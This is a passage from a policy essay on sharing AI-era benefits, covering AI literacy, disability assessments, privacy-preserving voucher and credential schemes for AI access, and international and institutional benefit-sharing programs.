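AI literacy is less clearly a separate good. Hendrick argues in *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?* that the term repackages existing skills and that critical thinking depends on knowledge of the subject. To spot an AI model's mistake about eviction law, Maria needs to know some eviction law, or where to look it up. The OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026) emphasizes declining reading skills, such as telling fact from opinion. If most of AI literacy is reading and general knowledge, Rawls's list may already cover it through fair equality of opportunity, which requires decent schools.

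A bigger difficulty is that officials would have to test people to compare their AI literacy, whereas Rawls chose goods that officials can compare without examining anyone. He also wrote that a scientific measure of the full range of capabilities is "impossible as a matter of practice, if not theoretically as well". The *opportunity* to become literate fits his list of goods much better, because anyone can check whether a free course exists, when it meets and whether it is offered in Spanish.

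AI literacy also isn't enough on its own. A job applicant who understands hiring software perfectly still can't see why it rejected her unless the employer has to tell her. Requiring employers to explain rejections would help every applicant, including those who would fail an AI literacy test. The argument is therefore a good case for courses and for rules about automated decisions, but a weak one for measuring each citizen's literacy and raising it where it is low.

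### When a score decides what someone gets

Some governments already measure abilities person by person. Britain's Personal Independence Payment helps with the extra costs of disability and long-term illness, regardless of income. In Sen's terms, it compensates people who are less able to convert resources into capabilities.

Claimants fill in a long form about 12 activities, and most then have an assessment with a health professional. Ten concern daily living: preparing food, eating and drinking, managing treatment, washing, using the toilet, dressing, speaking, reading, dealing with other people and making decisions about money. The other two are planning a journey and moving around. Someone who needs prompting to understand a complicated text gets 2 points for reading, and someone who can't read at all gets 8. The assessor must also consider whether the claimant can do each activity safely,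 to an acceptable standard, as often as needed and in a reasonable time.

This applies the counting method to one person, with points as weights and 8 points as the cutoff. In 2025–26, a daily living score of 8 points entitled a person to £73.90 a week and a score of 7 to nothing, so one point on an assessor's form could be worth more than £3,800 a year.

Under the rules, a difficulty must also come from a physical or mental condition to count, and the reading test assesses reading in the claimant's native language. If Maria lived in Britain and struggled with English legal letters, she would get no points for it.

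According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), 4 million people in England and Wales were entitled to PIP in April 2026. Assessing them is expensive and slow. The government's current five-year contracts for PIP and other health assessments are worth about £2 billion in total. New claims take 18 weeks to clear, up from 14 a year earlier, according to Benefits and Work's *PIP assessments continue to get tougher*. The department also reviews existing awards, and in the quarter to April it registered 130,000 planned reviews alongside 250,000 new claims. Over five years, 78% of planned reviews left the award unchanged or increased it.

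Claimants who disagree with a decision must first ask the department to reconsider. It changed the award in 28% of the reconsiderations it completed over the past five years. After that, they can appeal to an independent tribunal. Two figures about these appeals seem to conflict:

- Tribunals overturned 3% of all initial decisions that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025.
- Claimants won 63% of PIP hearings between July and September 2025, according to Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years*.

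The 3% and 63% figures can both be true because few cases reach a hearing, but neither is the error rate. The 3% leaves out people who were wrongly refused and gave up. The 63% covers only people who were determined enough to continue, and they probably had stronger cases than most. Nobody can work out the true rate from the files, because they contain only competing opinions about what each person can do and no record of whether someone could, for example, have cooked dinner last March.

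Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The share of assessed new claims that led to an award fell from 50% to 44% in a year. Assessors may have become stricter, as Benefits and Work concludes, or people with milder difficulties may have started applying.

Gopal (2026) reports in *The Lead Untangles* that an official review of PIP by the minister Stephen Timms, published on November 24, 2026, found that PIP doesn't fully consider people's needs and can be dehumanizing. This is close to what Wolff feared from making people prove what they lack. But the review didn't recommend ending individual assessment. According to the Campaign for Disability Justice's *The Timms Review* (2026), it proposed a better form, independent help with applications, and keeping PIP as a cash payment, with services as an option. A cash payment doesn't require anyone to check later whether a claimant who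 has trouble preparing food is eating any better.

### When a sample decides what a place gets

A government can avoid most of this if it uses the scores to decide where to spend money on schools, clinics and training. It can invite a random sample of people to take part, tell them their answers won't affect their own benefits, and publish only group results. PISA already works like this. It tests a sample of students to compare school systems, and the results don't affect any student's grades.

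The Alkire-Foster index suits this purpose because it can be broken down by region and by ability. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 adults in the example live in the north and have an index of 0.24, while the 600 in the south have an index of 0.09. Weighting each region's index by its share of the population gives (0.4 × 0.24) + (0.6 × 0.09) = 0.15, the national figure. The government can then see which abilities people in the north lack. If difficulty with official letters accounts for 300 of the 750 shortfalls nationwide, and most of the people affected live in the north, it can pay for reading classes and advice centers there or require the courts to write shorter letters.

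Under this arrangement, Maria can use the advice center without proving anything, whether or not she took part in the survey and whatever her score would have been.

But she may need something that few other people need, so the north could get an excellent advice center that she can't use. Suppose one adult in 10,000 is both deaf and blind. A country of ten million adults would have a thousand such people, yet a random sample of 1,000 adults would have less than a 10% chance of including any of them. If it did include one, that person would hardly affect the average.

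Surveys also miss people who decline to take part. In the ICECAP-A study, interviewers got responses from just over half of the 802 selected addresses, even though they tried some up to nine times. If the invitation is an official letter, people who can't understand official letters will be among the first to drop out.

A larger survey would reduce the problem of rare needs but wouldn't solve it. The government also needs a way for people to ask for individual help when the general service fails them. This brings back assessment for people who request something unusual, such as a specialist interpreter, because they will have to explain why they need it, but everyone else can use the general service without being assessed.

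### When scores mislead

People can fail a test on purpose. If Maria would get $500 for training by scoring below 50% on an AI literacy test, she has a reason to get a few answers wrong, and no examiner could prove she knew the right ones. Driver's license exams don't have this weakness because candidates gain by doing well. A voluntary sample removes most of the temptation for individuals, but the institutions that receive the money may still have reasons to distort the results. A district that gets more funding for a worse index could encourage its weakest readers to take part. A school rewarded for improvement could give students little help with the first test and coach them for the second. An independent statistics office should therefore choose the sample, run the tests and change the questions each time.

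The index gives officials a reason to help some people over others. At a cutoff of two, a person who lacks two abilities and regains one is no longer counted, so the total falls by two. A person who lacks four and regains one is still counted, so the total falls by only one. An official who wants the index to fall quickly would help the first person, though the second is worse off. Publishing the number of people at each level, as in the table of survey results above, would expose this.

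Low expectations distort even honest answers. Sen raised this problem for measures of satisfaction, but it also affects questions about capability. It may explain one result in the ICECAP-A study. Al-Janabi and colleagues expected people who had trouble moving around to feel less settled and secure, but found the opposite. These respondents may have adjusted to their limits, or they may have had stable lives for other reasons. An index that relied on such answers could direct money away from people because they had learned to live without it. Questions about specific tasks are less vulnerable. A man who says he is perfectly independent may still report that he couldn't get to a clinic ten miles away on Tuesday.

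Answers to specific questions can still fail to distinguish inability from choice, especially if the questions ask what people did instead of what they could do. Many surveys ask whether someone has used AI recently. A retired lawyer who dislikes chatbots and a man who can't read the screen would both answer no, so they would look equally deprived. The OECD reports that higher-performing students tend not to use AI, so counting non-users as lacking an ability could send help to the wrong schools.

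Interviewers can ask non-users why they don't use AI, but the answers need careful interpretation. A woman who says she isn't interested may mean that her husband keeps the phone. Interviewers learn more by asking her in private and then offering her a short, optional task with an AI model whose output contains a planted mistake. If she catches the mistake and says she would still rather call her cousin than use the model, she has the ability and doesn't need a training course.

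## Checking entitlement and use without watching individuals

People can refuse a survey, but if they refuse the checks on a monthly allowance, they lose it. The government has to keep confirming that Maria is entitled to hers, and if the allowance is AI access, a company also handles everything she types. Both can do their jobs with much less information than governments and companies usually collect.

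### What makes a check intrusive

How much a check intrudes on Maria's privacy depends partly on what it collects. A record that she received $100 in March reveals much less than a copy of her letter to the court. It also depends on whether anyone can link her records to each other. One question about late rent reveals little, but a year of questions under the same account could expose her debts, her health and her family quarrels. How long the records are kept matters too, because a thief or a later government can misuse only those that still exist.

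The last factor is how hard it is to refuse. World, the iris-scanning project formerly called Worldcoin, describes itself as voluntary. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that it now offers to put its scanners in offices, so that workers can prove on Zoom calls that they are human. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that it is also selling its checks to banks. Someone who would ignore a scanner in a shopping mall may feel unable to refuse one that their boss has installed, even though it collects the same data.

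### Counting each person once

An entitlement check has to catch people who enroll twice and confirm that the person collecting Maria's allowance in June is the one who enrolled in January.

A government with good civil registers already has most of what it needs to check entitlement. It can pay each tax or identity number once and use the death register to stop payments to people who have died, without collecting anything new about most residents. But some people are missing from the registers, and others have moved away without telling anyone. Identity numbers also aren't secret, so Maria needs a card or password to show that hers belongs to her.

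Biometric systems use physical traits to stop people from enrolling twice and to confirm their identity later. India's Aadhaar gives each resident a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints and iris scans. It compares new applicants with everyone already enrolled, and agencies can later check a person's fingerprint against the record.

Checking every person against every other requires extremely accurate scanners. Suppose a scanner mistakes two people for each other once in a billion comparisons. Ten million adults form about 50 trillion pairs, so the system would wrongly turn away roughly 50,000 people as duplicates.

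### Fingerprints and food in Jharkhand

The best evidence on how biometric checks affect a benefit comes from Jharkhand, an Indian state where poor families buy heavily subsidized grain from ration shops. Some of the grain never reaches them, a loss known as leakage. The state began requiring a family member to scan a finger at the shop. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports an experiment, covering about 15 million people, that randomized which areas got the requirement first.

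The fingerprint requirement didn't reduce leakage by itself. A shopkeeper could still hand over less than the full ration after a customer scanned her finger. But families who hadn't previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less.

Leakage fell later, when the state used the scan records to estimate how much grain each shop should have left and cut its next delivery accordingly. Many shops no longer had that grain, so families got less as well. The state applied this rule across the study areas at about the same time, so the evidence for its effects comes from comparing time periods rather than randomly chosen places.

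Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. Some lost it because the state had canceled their ration cards, claiming the cards belonged to "ghosts". The Wire reports that about 88% of the canceled cards belonged to genuine households.

The economist Jean Drèze and his colleagues called the results "pain without gain". Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* covers an exchange in which they argued that the brief fall in leakage didn't change that verdict, while Muralidharan and colleagues defended their more mixed summary. Both sides accept that the reforms hurt genuine recipients. Muralidharan and colleagues blame most of the harm on how the state managed the change, and one of their earlier experiments supports this.

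*Building State Capacity* (2014) studied biometric cards for work payments and pensions in Andhra Pradesh, with a randomized rollout covering 19 million people. Payments became faster and less corrupt without any loss of access. The rollout was incomplete, and people without a card could often still get paid. When Muralidharan and colleagues later drew five policy suggestions from their research, they put safeguards first.

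Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find in Jharkhand. The state said it had removed about 300,000 pensioners from its cash pension rolls but refused to publish the list, according to The Wire's *In Jharkhand’s Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable*. Researchers had to survey a town to find out who had lost a pension and why. Publishing names would have exposed people, but the state could have published the number of removals by village and reason, or let independent auditors contact a sample of those removed.

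The most useful lesson for AI access is that a fingerprint check can stop an impostor but can't stop a supplier from providing less than people are owed, for example by substituting a weaker model.

### Iris codes and the right to erase them

World's scanner, the Orb, turns photographs of a person's irises into a code and compares it with the codes of people who have already enrolled. Several regulators have objected. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found the collection unnecessary after World had scanned 8,302 people there, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong orders crypto project Worldcoin to halt operations in city* (2024). In Spain, a court upheld a temporary ban that followed complaints about children's data. The Spanish regulator had also found cases in which people consented without being properly informed and couldn't withdraw their consent, according to JURIST's *Spain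 High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision* (2024). The regulator issued another warning in February 2026, before World's planned return, but this wasn't a finding of a violation, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks*.

The most detailed ruling is from the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025). It reprimanded the foundation behind World for storing iris codes as plain text for almost ten months, and ordered it to obtain explicit consent and let people erase their data. By then World had started splitting each code into pieces, which it said it could no longer put back together, but the orders covered the pieces too. World argued that the codes weren't personal data, since no name was attached, and that relying on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of the system. World appealed, according to Coinspeaker's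 *German Regulator Orders World App to Delete All Biometric Data, Firm Appeals*.

The conflict World describes is real. If Maria could erase her code on Monday, she could enroll again on Tuesday and collect a second allowance. For a monthly payment, the government could erase her code at the end of the month, once that month's payment can no longer be claimed. A one-time grant of shares is harder because the record that prevents a second grant has to last as long as the program. Grants at birth could use the birth register instead of biometrics.

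### Wallets and personhood credentials

European Union countries are introducing digital identity wallets, phone apps that hold official documents and can show a single fact from them. Maria could prove that she is an adult resident without revealing her address or date of birth. But if the app presents the same digital signature each time, two companies can compare signatures and discover that she is a customer of both. Estonia's national identity card, by contrast, lets people sign contracts online, so it has to show which cardholder is acting.

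*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that would prove even less. It would certify only that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer. Maria's phone would show that she holds a valid credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each company would know her by a different pseudonym, perhaps user 4821 at one and user 907 at another, and they couldn't connect the two even with the issuer's help. But she would always be user 4821 to the first company, so she couldn't open a second account there.

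This design does not require biometrics. A state could, for example, issue one credential per tax number. The credential's accuracy would then depend on the civil register. Companies would still be unable to learn who Maria is, and the state would be unable to learn which companies she uses.

Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers, so that no single organization controls who counts as a person. That makes sense for an online forum, where a few extra accounts do little harm, but it would be a mistake for an allowance, because someone with credentials from three issuers could collect $300 a month instead of $100. The government would have to accept only one issuer or make the issuers check a common list, and either choice would give up some of the independence that Adler and colleagues wanted. The credential would also have to certify that its holder is an adult resident, because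 tourists could also prove that they are real people.

This machinery adds little for cash, because the agency has to know where to send Maria's money anyway. But the company that provides AI access sees each use, so it is worth separating the record of who is entitled to it from the record of what they do with it.

### A voucher the issuer can't recognize

In the early 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum invented the blind signature, which makes it possible to check people's entitlement without tracking what they do with it. It works like a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto a voucher inside that the issuer never sees.

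The method replaces each result with its remainder after division by a fixed number, 33 in this example, so 40 becomes 7. The issuer publishes 33 and 3, which anyone can use to check a signature, and keeps 7 private for signing.

1. Maria's phone picks a serial number for her voucher, 5, and a secret blinding factor, 2.
2. The phone disguises the serial number by calculating 5 × 2³ = 40, which becomes 7. It sends the 7 to the issuer along with proof that Maria is entitled to a voucher.
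3. The issuer confirms that she hasn't had this month's voucher yet. It signs by raising the number it received to the power of its private number: 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28. It sends back 28.
4. The phone removes the disguise by dividing by the blinding factor: 28 ÷ 2 = 14.
5. When Maria wants to use AI, her phone gives the company the serial number, 5, and the signature, 14. The company checks them with the public numbers: 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, so the voucher is genuine.

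The signature is correct because 5⁷ also leaves a remainder of 14. Maria has the same signature she would have received if the issuer had signed her serial number openly.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, while the company sees 5 and 14. Even if they share their records, they can't link the two pairs. Someone with serial number 13 and blinding factor 4 would also have sent the issuer a 7, because 13 × 4³ = 832, which leaves 7 when divided by 33. When voucher 5 comes back, the issuer knows that it signed the voucher for somebody entitled to one, but not who that person was.

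Anyone could break this example by noticing that 33 is 3 × 11 and working out the private number. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and they scramble the serial number first, which prevents people from inventing valid vouchers. The issuer could still cheat by signing Maria's vouchers with a private number it uses for nobody else. To prevent this, it should publish one set of public numbers for everyone, and her phone should reject signatures that don't match them.

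Allowances should also expire. One way to do this is to use a partially blind signature, which lets the issuer see an agreed part of the voucher, such as the month, but not its serial number. Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024) use these signatures in a system for anonymous access to language models. A small project called *LLM Tor* already lets people buy credits, have them blind-signed and redeem them over Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address.

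### Catching people who spend twice

Maria could copy her voucher and try to use it again. If every company checks a shared list of used serial numbers before it answers, the first use of voucher 5 works and the second fails. The list contains no names, and the government can delete it once that month's vouchers have expired.

A stronger method reveals the cheater's identity key. In Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, the design relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one doesn't. Each ticket has its own line,

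y = k + a × x

where k is the user's secret key, a is a number specific to the ticket, and x depends on the message she sends. Every use reveals one point on the line. Suppose k is 4 and a is 3. A message with x = 2 reveals y = 10, which fits infinitely many lines, so the key stays secret. If she reuses the ticket for a different message with x = 5, she also reveals y = 19. Now anyone can calculate that the slope is (19 − 10) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3 and the key is 10 − (3 × 2) = 4. Sending the same message again after a lost connection reveals nothing new, because it gives the same point.

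Crapis and Buterin propose punishing cheaters by confiscating their deposits. This suits paying customers better than people on a public allowance, many of whom couldn't afford a deposit. For them, refusing an attempt to use the same allowance twice is usually enough of a penalty.

AI answers also vary in cost, which complicates payment. A draft design from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF, 2026) lets people spend part of a credit and get anonymous change. Crapis and Buterin would instead charge the maximum price up front and refund the difference. An engineer who replied to them pointed out that refund sizes and response times could let a company link one person's requests. He suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes, which would hide these differences but waste an estimated 20% to 40% of the money, or $4 to $8 of a $20 allowance.

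### Counting tokens without reading prompts

To send a bill, a company needs to know which model answered, how many tokens went in and out, and what they cost. With vouchers, it doesn't need the user's name. But it still has to process the prompt to answer it. If Maria pastes in her eviction notice, the company receives the name and address at the top, which the blind signature doesn't hide.

Removing users' names from their conversations may not be enough to keep them anonymous. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could match anonymous conversations to customers using stored records of their earlier ones. They used real prompts from people chatting with AI models and from programmers working with AI agents. The matching software correctly identified at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the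 programmers and up to about 10% of the general users. It was set to wrongly match at most 10% of people who weren't in the stored records. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style made little difference.

The result for programmers comes from only about 30 people, who tend to return to the same projects. The figure for general users is more relevant to Maria, and it still means a company with old records might recognize one user in ten. The company would find it harder to recognize someone who had never used an account under her own name, though it could still group her anonymous conversations together.

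Protecting the content of prompts takes a different technology. Apple, Google and Meta have built services that process prompts inside sealed hardware meant to stop even their own staff from reading them. Pham and colleagues note that such services work only with certain models or providers. Methods that compute on encrypted prompts also offer strong protection, but they require too much computation for everyday use.

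The government can check most of what it pays for without reading anyone's prompts. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. Auditors could compare the vouchers a company redeems with the total tokens its chips produced. Sastry and colleagues also recommend excluding small-scale computing from such oversight, which would keep inspectors away from Maria's own devices.

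Totals won't reveal every kind of cheating. *Token Inflation* (2026) examines how dishonest providers can overcharge for language model use. Maria's phone could count the words in an answer, but not the hidden tokens that many models produce before answering. If she disputed the bill, she might have to give up her anonymity. With test accounts, an auditor can send identical tasks to several companies and compare the charges without involving any recipient.

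### Anonymity and misuse

AI companies have a reason to want more than a token count, because they look for people who use their models to write malware, run scams or plan attacks. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for this purpose on all use of its API, the service through which other software connects to its models. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks, and the company usually keeps them for up to 30 days. Customers need OpenAI's approval to opt out.

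In August 2026 OpenAI said that eligible API customers could have their prompts and responses deleted after processing. ContentGrip's *Can zero-retention AI still catch harmful use?* describes OpenAI's plan to detect patterns of misuse with a new system that wouldn't show the content to staff. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* makes an exception for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which the company has to report by law. These terms are aimed at businesses with sensitive data, but a government that buys AI access for ten million people could demand the same terms for them, so that a tenant's eviction papers get as much protection as a bank's records.

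Companies also check who their users are. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that some users may have to provide government identification, with no exceptions. Anthropic requires it for some uses of its Claude models. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* quotes the company's reasoning: "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company shares the data only with the firm that runs the checks, unless the law requires it to share the data with others.

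Fully anonymous vouchers conflict with these checks. Someone planning an attack can split the work into a hundred innocent-looking questions, and the company can see the pattern only if it knows that one person asked them all. If it blocks one voucher, she can use another. Crapis and Buterin suggest a second deposit that the company can destroy, but not keep, if a user breaks its rules, so that it gains nothing from false accusations. But the company would still have to recognize misuse from a single request, and an innocent user could lose her deposit.

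A pseudonym that stays the same within one company is a better compromise for most public allowances. The company could spot a pattern of misuse, suspend user 4821 and keep her from returning, without learning her name or what she does elsewhere. She could appeal by proving that she controls the pseudonym. But the company can also link her conversations there, and if one contains her name, it can attach her name to all the others. A government could therefore offer unlinkable vouchers for ordinary models and require pseudonyms for agents and other systems that could do serious harm.

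### Lost phones, pressure and missing papers

Because blind signatures hide which vouchers are Maria's, the issuer can't cancel her unused ones if she loses or breaks her phone. If it replaced lost vouchers anyway, she could claim to have lost some that she still had. The easiest remedy is to issue a $20 allowance in weekly batches of $5, so that she loses at most $5 and gets new vouchers the following week.

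A husband who controls his wife's phone can use her vouchers or read her conversations, and no signature will show that he isn't her. She needs a way to move her allowance to another device in private, for example at a library or benefits office, without a notification on the old phone. Cash payments have the same problem if he controls her bank account.

People may also sell their credentials, regardless of the resale rules. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", in which people pass identity checks and then hand the accounts to bots. They recommend that credentials expire or that holders confirm their identity regularly, which would limit how long a buyer can use one. But each confirmation could also exclude people who are ill, work long hours or live far from an office. Tying a credential to its holder's bank account or pension would discourage her from selling it, but a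 thief or an abusive partner who obtained it could then take much more.

Many people would fail companies' current checks. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, temporary paper documents or digital driver's licenses. It also requires a code sent by text message for some accounts and limits how many accounts can share a phone number, which is awkward for families with one phone. A public program should let people without documents enroll in person, with a social worker or another trusted person vouching for them. For people without phones, it could print vouchers to use at a library computer.

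Stopping payments before investigating, as Britain did with Child Benefit, can cost honest recipients far more than it saves. Suppose the government suspects 10,000 people who receive $100 a month, takes three months to decide, and is wrong about 88% of them, as Jharkhand was about ration cards. Stopping the payments would save $360,000 on the 1,200 false claims but withhold $2.64 million from 8,800 entitled people. It would save more than it withheld if most of the suspected claims were false, which is a reason to investigate a small random sample first.

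### What each good requires

| Good | Facts about the recipient | What her use reveals | How long records have to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat cash or equal dividends from a public fund | Identity, residence, that she is alive, where to send the money | Nothing to the agency, though her bank sees card payments | Until the deadline for appeals and audits |
| Shares in her own name | The same, plus sales and heirs | Nothing | As long as anyone owns the shares |
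| AI access through an ordinary account | Identity and residence | Prompts and token counts, linked to her account | Depends on the provider's contract |
| AI access through blind-signed vouchers | Identity and residence | Prompts and token counts, with no account attached | Serial numbers, until the vouchers expire |
| Help based on an individual capability score | What she can't do, and often why | Whether the help worked | Until the next assessment or appeal |
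| Local services based on a voluntary survey | Answers from people who agree to take part | Nothing about individual users | Until researchers have checked the results |

AI access can come close to cash on the entitlement side, but the privacy of the prompts depends on the provider's hardware and contract.

Cryptography helps least with individual capability scores. A claimant could use her phone to prove that she scored enough points on a disability assessment without revealing which activities she finds difficult. But an assessor would first have to ask her about washing, dressing and using the toilet, and she would lose the help if she refused to answer.

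## Sharing with countries and institutions instead of individuals

A donor can avoid checking individuals almost entirely by giving the good to a government, a university, a hospital or a public laboratory. Some goods are also more useful undivided. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes a grant of 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer for work by David Baker, who shared a Nobel Prize for designing proteins. If those hours were split equally among ten million adults, each would get less than two seconds. The drawback is that Maria no longer has a share she can count, and she benefits only if the institution does something that helps her.

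### What a country could receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the fullest account of the options. It divides them into development resources, access to AI systems, and financial proceeds. It also describes different motives for sharing, and each option suits some motives better than others.

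**Development resources** are what a country needs to build AI itself: chips, data, trained engineers and knowledge of how to train models. They best support technological self-determination, which is a country's ability to develop and regulate technology to suit its own people. For example, if the leading models handle a country's language badly, the country could train a model that handles it better. The main difficulty is security, because chips that can train a model to spot crop diseases can also train one that helps design weapons. The resources also depend on one another, so a country with chips but few engineers may get little use from the chips.

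**Access to AI systems** can help a country's economy sooner, since someone else has already built the model. Governments can also offer access to other countries in return for following safety standards. But depending on access is risky, because a government that offers it on conditions can also withdraw it. Price and connectivity are also obstacles. Dennis and colleagues point out that a $20 monthly subscription costs at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries, and that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection.

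**Financial proceeds** could come from taxes, shares in AI companies or a voluntary promise such as the Windfall Clause. Money best serves economic growth and poverty relief because a country can spend it on AI, roads or vaccines. The main difficulty is getting anyone to pay. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

What is shared also affects competition between powerful countries. A country has less reason to race for the lead if it expects a share of the gains either way. But Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing the technology itself could bring a trailing country close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. Sharing money carries less of this risk, although a government could still spend it on chips.

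*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from an Oxford group, proposes one bargain that combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous uses of AI. Nuclear treaties offer a precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for promised help with civilian nuclear power. The bargain slowed the spread of the weapons, but many countries have come to resent the permanent division between countries with and without the right to have them.

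### A working program for researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers computing time, models and data. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run it.

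That $7 million a year pays for coordination, training and a website where people apply. Federal agencies, universities and companies supply the computing. For example, Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* says the company is contributing a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If an hour rents for $2, the contribution is worth $2 million.

Adding up such gifts is hard because one machine can do as much computing in an hour as another does in many. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated that early projects had access to about 3.3 million "GPU or node hours", but a node can contain several chips. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) avoids this problem in its own program by converting every chip into a standard unit based on its performance.

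To get a large NAIRR allocation, a researcher submits a three-page proposal and justifies the amount requested. Small projects can get a capped amount within two weeks, according to *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). If a good project needs more than a machine has available, the program looks for capacity on another, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Competitions like this can favor institutions that are already strong. In Britain's program, applicants score one another's proposals, and the UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* lists previous use of the specialized chips as one criterion. This helps reviewers avoid wasting scarce computing, but it puts a small college that has never had such chips at a disadvantage. Reserving some computing for first-time users would help.

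The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reports that its National AI Research Resource pilot has supported more than 800 research projects and thousands of innovators and students. These figures don't measure how much research the program made possible. NSF could estimate that by comparing the research of applicants who narrowly won computing time with that of applicants who narrowly missed it. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calculated that all the computing allocated early in the pilot could have trained a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. A program of that size can support many useful projects and still leave universities dependent on AI companies.

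Institutions also differ in how well they can turn AI access into useful results. Brazil's national mathematics institute will study what research centers need, such as engineers and training, to turn AI access into scientific progress. A public hospital in São Paulo will test an AI system for organizing clinical records, using only artificial data or records with patients' identities removed. Both are among 14 projects sharing $1 million and up to $1 million in AI credits under OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Results are due in 2027. The mathematics institute will also evaluate the "Right to AI" put forward by OpenAI, its funder, so it should publish its methods and data along with its conclusions.

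### An international fund that doesn't exist yet

The United Nations has proposed a Global Fund for AI to help poorer countries acquire basic skills, computing power, data and models. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes the plan, published in July 2025. The plan sorts countries into five tiers, from those just starting with AI to those that develop it. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of countries move up from the bottom tier in two to four years. Independent technical panels would assess proposed investments, and a committee that includes donors and beneficiaries would guide decisions. Countries would receive money as they met agreed goals.

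All contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions.

The fund was still a proposal in late November 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so it had no recipients or results. The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks a milestone as completed, but that milestone was submitting the report.

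A regional program, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, has moved further. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were putting it into practice in October, starting with five countries.

If the Global Fund raised $3 billion, giving it to institutions would make more sense than dividing it among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. Each person would get a single payment of about $4.30. Institutions might use the same money for things no individual could buy with that amount, such as tests of medical chatbots in dozens of languages.

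### What the donor's auditors check

The donor's auditors can do their work without knowing the name of a single resident.

| What the donor gives | What auditors examine | What a clean audit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips or computing time | Deliveries, electricity use, and the hours each project received | All the projects may come from one university in the capital |
| Access to AI models | The contract, total use, and answers to test questions in local languages | Clinics without internet access never use the service |
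| Money | Bank transfers, budgets and purchase records | The spending may not help anyone outside the ministry |

Limits on dangerous uses require more oversight. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify computing jobs to check that nobody is using shared resources to train a high-risk model. The number of chips a job uses and the length of time it runs would give some indication. But a recipient country may see foreign inspection of its laboratories as a loss of the independence it was promised.

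Even if the donor shows restraint, a government could use donated chips against its own residents. A ministry could use them for facial recognition at protests, for example. The contract should forbid this, and an independent body needs enough access to the ministry's systems to check.

### When the benefits stop at the government

Suppose a donor gives a government $100 million to bring AI to its health service. The ministry buys the right chips at a fair price and installs them in the capital's teaching hospital, but a farmer two days' travel away still depends on a clinic with no electricity.

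Some money may also be stolen. In "Elite Capture of Foreign Aid" (2022), Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers studied 22 countries that relied heavily on aid. When World Bank payments arrived, deposits from those countries in offshore havens rose by an amount equal to about 7.5% of the aid. The researchers couldn't trace individual dollars, but the timing suggests that officials or their associates took some of the money.

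**Direct payments across borders** bypass the government. If delivery costs 10%, the $100 million would give two million poor adults $45 each. But the donor or a charity would again have to check individuals, identifying those adults and confirming that they were paid. Dennis and colleagues also note legitimate concerns about outsiders deciding how to allocate resources within a country. The $45 may be worth more to the farmer than a chip in the capital, but it won't connect her clinic to the power grid.

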